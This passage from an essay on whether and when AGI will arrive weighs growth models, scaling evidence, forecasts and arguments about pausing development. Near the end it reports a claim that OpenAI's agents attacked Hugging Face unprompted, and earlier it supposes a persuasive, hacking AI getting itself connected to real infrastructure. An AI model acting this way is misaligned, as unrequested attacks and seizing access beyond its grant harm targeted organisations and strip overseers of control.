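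The usual reply is that AI will go on to do the remaining tasks too. Automating 99 per cent of the engineer's work instead of 90 raises the maximum productivity gain from tenfold to a hundredfold, and automating all of it removes the limit. The cost disease strengthens the incentive to automate, because companies save more as human work becomes more expensive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines have at least some ability at every task, wages eventually rise enough to make machines cheaper than people for all of them, and growth becomes explosive.

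The reply seems right about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Putting 90 per cent into the formula assumes a weaker machine. Even with the stronger machines, people would keep some work because customers want a human being or the law requires one. They would still be employed to play football, for example, but not to do rewiring. The remaining work could absorb most spending and hold growth down, but society would already have changed enormously if nearly everything except nursing and football cost almost nothing.

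How long the last tasks hold out matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti ran two main simulations, neither of which has AGI suddenly arriving:

- Machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been if growth had stayed constant.
- All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

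The second simulation produces explosive growth, but only after a long delay. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Both sides forecast growth, but they mostly disagree about when machines will be able to do the remaining work, which is part of the arrival question.

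### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effects is probably the best-known low one. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. When AI cuts the cost of some tasks by a modest amount:

Productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI made a tenth of the economy's work 20 per cent cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by 2 per cent. Acemoglu's first draft, from April 2024, filled in the formula as follows:

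1. About 20 per cent of tasks are "exposed", meaning that AI could do them or help substantially with them.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI on only about 23 per cent of the exposed tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
3. Experiments with AI tools suggested savings of about 27 per cent on labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 15 per cent.
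4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15.4 per cent gives 0.71 per cent.

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) explains that the last figure is the total gain over ten years, not an annual one, and equals about 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Acemoglu then lowered the total to less than 0.55 per cent, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and some later gains would have to come from harder ones.

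The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the three inputs, and doubling all of them makes it eight times as large. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and, according to Jones and Tonetti, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also keeps his framework and re-estimates the inputs from newer studies. The 23 per cent comes from research on computer vision at the prices of the time, so it should rise as AI gets cheaper.

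*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. The paper's formula includes savings on work that people already do, but not drugs that nobody would have discovered without AI or improvements in AI made by AI.

The main problem with applying Acemoglu's estimate to the conditional claim is that he measured the effects of the AI of his time over ten years. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) criticize low estimates in general for considering recent models such as GPT-4 but leaving out later ones. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and a new industrial revolution immediately afterwards could accept his estimate of 0.07 points a year without changing their mind.

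Putting figures for AGI into the same formula would not fix the estimate either, because the formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes and fails for the large ones that the conditional claim is about. Suppose AGI cut the cost of every task by 90 per cent. The formula would give a productivity gain of 90 per cent. But if every task takes a tenth of the resources, the same resources produce ten times as much, a gain of 900 per cent.

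O'Neill and colleagues think growth forecasts differ so widely mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to economists' belief in weak links. The first explanation fits Acemoglu's paper and the second fits Jones and Tonetti's, so citing both as "what economists think" hides the fact that their forecasts are low for different reasons.

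### Factories and electric motors

A machine that could transform an industry may also take decades to do so. The economic historian Paul David gave the classic account of such a delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines, so managers had to put machines where the shafts could reach them. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The big gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

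All this required new buildings, and engineers and managers who knew how to design them, and many old factories still had years of use left. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about twenty more years to reach half. For nearly forty years after Edison's first power station opened, dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", as IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* puts it.

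*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, applies this history to AI. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the title doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. The essay describes four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies build products with it, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. People then learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only happen so fast, and a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones.

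In a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having access to AI from using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Institutions can be even slower to adopt technology. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

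They also describe gains that competition cancels. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read and neither side is better off. Unlike the other arguments about diffusion, this one implies a permanently smaller effect rather than a delay, at least in work where the aim is to beat somebody else.

### Capability, power and milestones

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about "intelligence" confuse capability with power (discussed in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is how well a system performs tasks, and power is its ability to change the world around it. An AI might plan a city's water supply better than any engineer and still have no power over the water until someone connects it to the pumps. Many of the limits on AI are external in this way, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor say that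 these limits should be external.

This is a useful description, but it is less convincing as a reason not to worry. A system as persuasive and as good at hacking as the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear could get itself connected to the pumps. Owners also have reasons to hand power to AI. If one shipping company lets AI run its fleet and cuts its costs by a fifth, its competitors will find it hard to keep asking a person to approve every decision.

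*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. In its view, if a company announced that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and policymakers would have no reason to act on the news. This seems right for a hospital, which would have the same staff, computer systems and legal duties the morning after the announcement as it had before.

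This seems less true of an AI company, which could put AGI to work on its own research at once. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner (2026) recommends that people who expect a sudden change name the milestone they think will cause it, and she suggests fully automated AI research as one option. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that obstacles outside the laboratory would still slow the development and deployment of powerful AI. They admit in a footnote to their guide, however, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

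Narayanan and Kapoor's position is mainly about AI's effects, but readers have often taken it as a claim about whether transformative AI will arrive. Interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, which they found strange. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view.

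### How much of the delay could AI remove?

People don't have to wire a building to use a chatbot, and a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they think it removes only one step of many and has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also give little weight to the chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. In a comment on AI as Normal Technology, one reader replied that AI companies' revenue had grown about as fast as any on record, but granted that revenue is an imperfect measure of use.

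A better reply is that AGI, unlike the dynamo, could redesign the factory itself. People spent much of the forty-year delay working out new layouts, training engineers and learning what the motors were good for. Adopting AI now takes similar work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly to farmers, to fit its models to jobs like recommending where to spray pesticide. An AI that can do any job can do those engineers' work for thousands of customers at once. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from old ones that were slow to change. Electricity spread in a similar way, first in growing industries that were building new factories anyway.

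AI could shorten some parts of this delay but not others. Suppose that of the forty years electrification took, thirty had gone to design, training and learning, and ten to construction, legal disputes and waiting for permission. An AI that did the first part instantly would still leave a ten-year delay. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever its designer is. A delay of a few years therefore seems close to certain in most regulated or physical industries. A much longer delay would depend on how strongly people resisted and whether the law let them.

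*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies from the fact that its effects may well be gradual at first. The objection is fair, since almost anything that spreads through an economy looks gradual at the beginning, but it doesn't show that AI will behave differently.

### Small, or large but late?

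Several of the people who make these arguments expect AI to matter a great deal. Jones writes that it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity and say that they could be considered sceptics only in Silicon Valley. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to expect a gradual path over the next few decades to something very much like AGI, which could replace people in much of what they do. The post says that if that is his view, "normal" is the wrong word for it. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world that far ahead.

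Even if AI raises annual growth only modestly, its effect could eventually be large. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy ten times as large as it would otherwise have been. If that takes ten years, AI adds about 26 per cent a year to output. Over forty years it adds about 6 per cent a year, and over a century a little over 2 per cent. Only the first of these is close to explosive growth. An economist who rules out 30 per cent growth could therefore still expect AI to have an effect this large, but over a longer period.

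If a job disappears over forty years, most of the people doing it can retire and younger people can choose other work, but if it disappears in five, the people doing it lose their jobs. A long delay would therefore considerably weaken the case for urgency about wages and employment, even for someone who accepted that transformative AI would matter a great deal if it were built.

Jones argues that weak links may bring the risks of AI forward even while they hold back its benefits. To produce something, a company needs every link in the chain to work, but an attacker has to break only one. According to the table of weak links, an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to output. Yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory without waiting for companies to reorganise production.

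When Ben says that AGI would change little, Anna should ask him by when. If he means by 2040, he may agree with her completely about 2080. He rejects the conditional claim only if he means that the change would never come, and slow adoption by companies isn't enough to support that. He would have to show that machines will never take over some essential work, or that competition will keep cancelling the gains.

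## Can it be built, and when do forecasters expect it?

Anna thinks engineers are decades away from knowing how to build AGI. Few people who follow the field go further and call it impossible. Most experts in the industry agree that AGI can be built and disagree about when, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. The technical dispute is mainly about whether the methods behind today's AI will get there. (Whether people would hold back from building something they could build is a separate question.)

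### Is scale enough?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train them further by trial and error, rewarding correct answers. In the first stage, a model's errors fall predictably as developers add computing power and data, a pattern called a scaling law. For example, if ten times the computing power cuts the error by a tenth, another tenfold increase cuts it by a tenth of what remains. These laws have held through several tenfold increases.

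People whom Sarma and colleagues call "scaling maximalists" see no reason for the pattern to stop. They expect larger models, with modest improvements and tools such as search, to reach AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. They also count on AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares this view. In January 2026 he predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

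A scaling law describes a model's errors in predicting text, though, not what a model with fewer errors will be able to do. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that models that generate text one piece at a time can't reach human-level intelligence, because they have no model of how the world works, can't sense it and can't plan. He proposes a different design that learns abstract features of the world by observing it. Even so, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer, so needing a new idea doesn't have to mean a long wait. Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning, which includes both language models and LeCun's alternative, is enough to reach human-level AI. People as skeptical as he is often expect AGI in the 2050s or later.

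Scaling may also run out of data or money. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that developers will use up the good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows how well text written by AI can replace it. Each further step of the same size also costs ten times as much as the last. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that computing clusters could cost $1 trillion by about 2030, close to the most the American economy could sustain.

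If scaling up current models isn't enough to produce transformative AI, those models might still help researchers find the missing idea. The strongest sceptics deny this too, because they think finding it will take a conceptual leap that present systems can't make.

Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so a rise alone shouldn't persuade anyone. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching models that cost at least $10 billion to train. If those models still fail at unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long, multi-step tasks, that would be strong evidence against the scaling view. If they succeed, or if AI systems built with present methods invent a better design on their own, that would seriously undercut the claim that new human ideas are needed. But either side could dismiss the result by redefining "present methods". Someone could call the trial-and-error training of recent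 years a new idea, or a modest improvement to an old one. A fair test would require both sides to say in advance which changes would count as new.

### What AI could do by late 2026

METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also attempted, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but has recently doubled about every four months.

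A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave the model alone for that long. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 12-hour horizon might be as short as 5 hours or as long as 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the uncertainty about horizons matters less for forecasting dates than it seems. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast date by about five months.

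*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth on METR's chart came while models were in this easier range.

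METR's tasks may also be unlike most jobs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason for the gap between coding and judgment is that a computer can check a program or a proof at once, which makes trial-and-error training easy, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice.

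AI has improved very quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check. The best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent when the set was launched in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of the scaling dispute because it puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out what to do. People can solve all of them. The best leading model scored 0.5 per cent at the benchmark's release in March 2026. Six months later, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software around the model, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing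 what the model keeps in view. Critics can fairly attribute part of the higher score to the software, but even the lower score counts against the prediction that language models would fail at unfamiliar problems.

AI has had less success in real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies, where the work is messier than a benchmark. He finds that the research tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than METR's trend would suggest. The gap widened between June and October 2026, when the length of task at which OpenAI's systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the trend implied.

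METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic gives more support to the scaling view. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

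There are good reasons for caution, and METR itself gives several of them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public has to take much of the conclusion on trust. The speed-up applies to tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these informal answers very weak evidence.

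The Anthropic and OpenAI findings are compatible, because AI can double a company's pace by helping researchers even if it usually fails when they hand it a long project. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, where AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. That would require AI to acquire research judgment very quickly, and the tests METR published two weeks later give little sign of it. Overall, the evidence from 2026 is evidence against the claim that present methods have nearly reached their limit, but it doesn't show that they will reach AGI.

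### The "less than 1 per cent" argument

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest that included a question about the chance of AGI by 2043. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4 per cent. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time, and both still thought that AGI was likely eventually and that its effects would probably be enormous.

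The figure is low partly because their "transformative AGI" has to do nearly all valuable work, physical as well as mental, for no more than $25 an hour, including the cost of training and any robot bodies. It also has to be in large-scale use by 2043. An AI as intelligent as people, which advised governments and wrote best-selling books, wouldn't count if it was too expensive to replace most workers. An AI that could cheaply do half of all human work wouldn't count either.

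They divide the path into ten steps, estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed, and multiply.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Companies make enough chips and electricity | 46% |
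| Regulation doesn't delay it too long | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The second step is included because people take decades to learn skilled work, partly through trial and error. An AI learning to make soufflés this way would still have to wait for each one to bake. To be ready by 2043, AI would need to learn from simulations or recorded examples, or have many copies learning at once.

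The third step lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing power would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. The price would have to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected better chips to lower it by a factor of 100 at most, so most of the fall would have to come from software that needs less computation than a brain. But other estimates they discuss go as low as 10^15 operations a second. On their price assumptions, that would have cost $2.50 an hour in 2023, well under the limit.

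Multiplying the ten chances is valid if each one assumes success at every earlier step, which is easy to get wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump six hurdles to the Republican nomination and a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 per cent.

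A technology can work the same way. Suppose it needs five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance when considered alone. Multiplying gives about 3 per cent. Now suppose that all five depend on whether AI speeds up research. If it does, each step has a 90 per cent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. The two cases are equally likely, so each step still has a 50 per cent chance overall. But the chance that all five succeed is:

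0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = about 30 per cent

The simple multiplication was too low by a factor of almost ten. Using the correct conditional chances would have avoided the error, because success at the first step raises the chance of the second to 82 per cent, and the chance of each later step, once the earlier ones have succeeded, is close to 90 per cent. A separate 20 per cent chance of a breakthrough that makes all five steps unnecessary would raise the total further, to 44 per cent.

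Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They say their figures are properly conditional and the steps are general enough to cover almost any route to AGI. They also apply the same method to 2100 and get 41 per cent, which shows that it doesn't always produce tiny numbers.

The defence is only partly successful. For the chips step, they give equal weight to seven scenarios, in which AGI needs anything from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. But an AI cheap enough to pass the cost step probably wouldn't need a billion wafers. Removing the two largest scenarios raises the probability of the chips step from 46 to 64 per cent, but raises the overall probability only from 0.4 to about 0.6 per cent, so this possible mistake doesn't explain why their estimate is so low.

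A more serious problem is that AI research assistants could improve several steps together, as in the example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this was unlikely to happen before transformative AGI itself arrived. They point out that steam engines helped people mine coal for more steam engines without causing a sudden takeoff. They also argued that research was limited more by funding than by brainpower. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against their view when applied to software, but not to power stations or robots.

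Other events since 2023 bear on particular steps:

- **Algorithms:** The results on ARC-AGI-3 and the longer time horizons make 60 per cent look too low.
- **Learning:** Trial-and-error training has worked very well in coding and mathematics. The weak results on judgment suggest that the problem remains where feedback is slow.
- **Cost:** AI now does programming tasks that take people hours, and nobody pays $250,000 an hour for it. For that kind of work, at least, the estimate based on the brain was far too high.
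- **Chips and power:** Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure.

Raising the first three steps to 90, 80 and 80 per cent, and the chips step to 64, would bring the total to about 8 per cent. Counting only mental work would then remove the robots step and bring the total to 14 per cent. Leaving out delays from regulation and from AI itself, which depend largely on choices rather than technical feasibility, would raise it to 22 per cent. These inputs are only illustrative, but more than half of the rise from 0.4 to 22 per cent comes from the last two changes, which alter the question being forecast.

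### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many users, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger AI system. AI Impacts, the group behind Katja Grace's surveys, asked AI researchers in 2023 about high-level machine intelligence.

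| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, given arrival before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system that passes a set of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system that passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
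| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2047 |

The institute also asked superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and their median was 2047 under the same condition. Most of these dates have moved closer. The AI Impacts date was 2060 a year earlier, and Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 Metaculus's date for AGI was about 2070. The AI Impacts date also depends on the question's wording, since the same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour.

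The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a demanding target, an AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Sarma and colleagues treat *AI 2027* as the most detailed statement of the scaling view, in which AGI arrives as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of AI Futures estimate that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

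The expert panel's 2050 is easy to misread as the year by which AGI is more likely than not. It is a median that assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore roughly:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent some years after 2050, though this is only approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different experts. AI Impacts' 2047 is the year by which the estimated chance reaches 50 per cent, taking into account the possibility that such machines never arrive. The two forecasts are therefore further apart than the dates suggest, even before allowing for their different definitions.

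Two experts could both give 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and still disagree widely about how likely it is to arrive. If one gives AGI a 95 per cent chance of arriving this century and the other 20 per cent, their chances of AGI by 2050 are about 48 and 10 per cent. For the second expert, there is no year this century by which AGI is more likely than not.

Even an unconditional median can be misleading. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that many people expect AGI either before 2030 or much later, because developers can't keep increasing computing power at the present rate for long. Someone who puts a 45 per cent chance on AGI arriving in the next five years, and 1 per cent on each year after that, has a median ten years away, even though she thinks AGI is very unlikely to arrive in that particular year.

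## If it can be built, might people still not build it?

If Anna says that AGI won't exist by 2045, she may mean that nobody will know how to build it by then. She may also mean that somebody will know how, but that a law, a change of heart or a war will get in the way. A forecast of arrival has to allow for both:

Chance that AGI exists by a date = chance that people could build it by then × chance that they do, if they could

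Someone who puts these chances at 70 and 60 per cent should give AGI a 42 per cent chance of existing by that date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included both kinds of obstacle in their ten steps. The last five steps cover regulation, setbacks from AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression, and the probabilities of getting past them multiply to about 38 per cent. Even if all the engineering went well, they would still expect something else to keep transformative AGI from arriving by 2043.

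Governments could agree to ban AGI, or a country that is home to most of the companies able to build it could ban it alone. The companies could also decide not to build it. Public opposition could prevent them from getting land and electricity for data centres, or make AI research a disreputable job. Development could also stop without anyone choosing to stop it, because investors lost patience, a war cut off the supply of advanced chips, or there wasn't enough power to run them.

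Most of these would only delay transformative AI, because legislatures repeal bans, companies change their minds, and investors come back. That makes "people won't build it by 2040" much easier to defend than "people will never build it". A pause of a few weeks is hardly evidence for either claim.

### Will rivals always go ahead?

The usual argument that AI is inevitable is that competition will keep everyone building it. If one company stops, another will take its customers, and if the United States stops, China will overtake it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, though companies could keep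 new abilities from the public.

People can easily call a pause in AI development infeasible when they mean that they don't want one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi takes Amodei to be objecting to America pausing without China, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. If he wouldn't, rivals aren't his main reason for continuing to build AI.

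Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses simple games to question whether rivalry makes racing sensible. In one, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit of wealth, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice, because it gains nine units if the rival holds back and loses one unit instead of ten if the rival builds. But if building would certainly destroy everything, both players would lose ten units, and a builder would also lose the one spent on building. Neither player would then have a reason to build, even if the other were about to.

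Grace also works through a 50 per cent chance of destruction. For any chance p, her numbers give:

Advantage of building if the rival holds back = 9 − 20p

Advantage of building if the rival builds = 9 − 10p

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
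| Over 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Between 45 and 90 per cent, each player does best by copying the other. Both can hold back indefinitely, as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

Grace says that she made the numbers up, and the result depends heavily on how bad she assumes destruction would be. If each player would lose a hundred units from it instead of ten, because extinction is much worse than losing a race, building alone stops being worthwhile when the risk of destruction reaches about 8 per cent. The 90 per cent limit doesn't change, since a player whose rival builds anyway can't prevent the disaster by abstaining. The median AI researcher in the survey Grace cites gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Two governments that believed this might be in a race that neither could sensibly leave, but if they put the risk above 8 per cent, they could both leave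 together.

If AI laboratories were to leave the race together, each would need to know what the others were doing. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) of making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Inspections would help even if the inspectors had no power to stop anything.

Even when a rival is racing, it can be better to work on safety than to race. In another of Grace's models, the players divide their effort between safety and building AI first, and each player's safety research is half as useful to the other as to itself. In one example, misaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety. The other player's best strategy is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning.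 This depends on the rival using the research, which a company in a hurry might not do.

The argument from rivalry is stronger when many organisations could build AGI, because it takes only one of them to go ahead. If two organisations each have a 90 per cent chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 81 per cent. With ten organisations, the chance that all of them do is 35 per cent. In practice their decisions wouldn't be independent, since a single law or a frightening accident could stop all ten. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier. But the computing power needed for a given level of ability is falling quickly, so restraint will probably get harder the longer it has to last.

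### Technologies that people held back

Grace's other reply is a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. People can also be slow to pursue a valuable technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

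These cases are good evidence against the idea that people build whatever is profitable. How much they imply about AI depends on how similar AI is to them.

Genetic editing of human embryos looks like the most encouraging example of people choosing not to use a technology. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided it without a treaty, even though Grace thinks it would make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But embryo editing is a poor way to get ahead of a rival, because a government that started now would wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, whereas an AI company can sell a better model as soon as it is ready. Editing babies also horrifies many people who have never thought about international competition, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and would notice if they lost them.

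Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, is a closer match. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. At a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, they replaced the moratorium with safety rules that prohibited some experiments and allowed most to proceed with precautions. As with AI, the people giving the warning were doing the work themselves, and a few laboratories led the field. They faced much less commercial pressure than AI developers do, because the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet. Even so, the moratorium lasted only about seven months, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers will delay a valuable technology to make it safer, but it gives little reason to think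 they would abandon one.

Nuclear weapons are also on Grace's list, and she calls non-proliferation an impressive piece of coordination. It has limited how many countries have the bomb, but one country had already built it. Transformative AI would likewise arrive even if only one country built it.

### What has slowed down since 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and tens of thousands of others signed the statement. It had no legal force, and no leading AI company stopped work because of it.

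Pressure to slow AI development came from inside the industry in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

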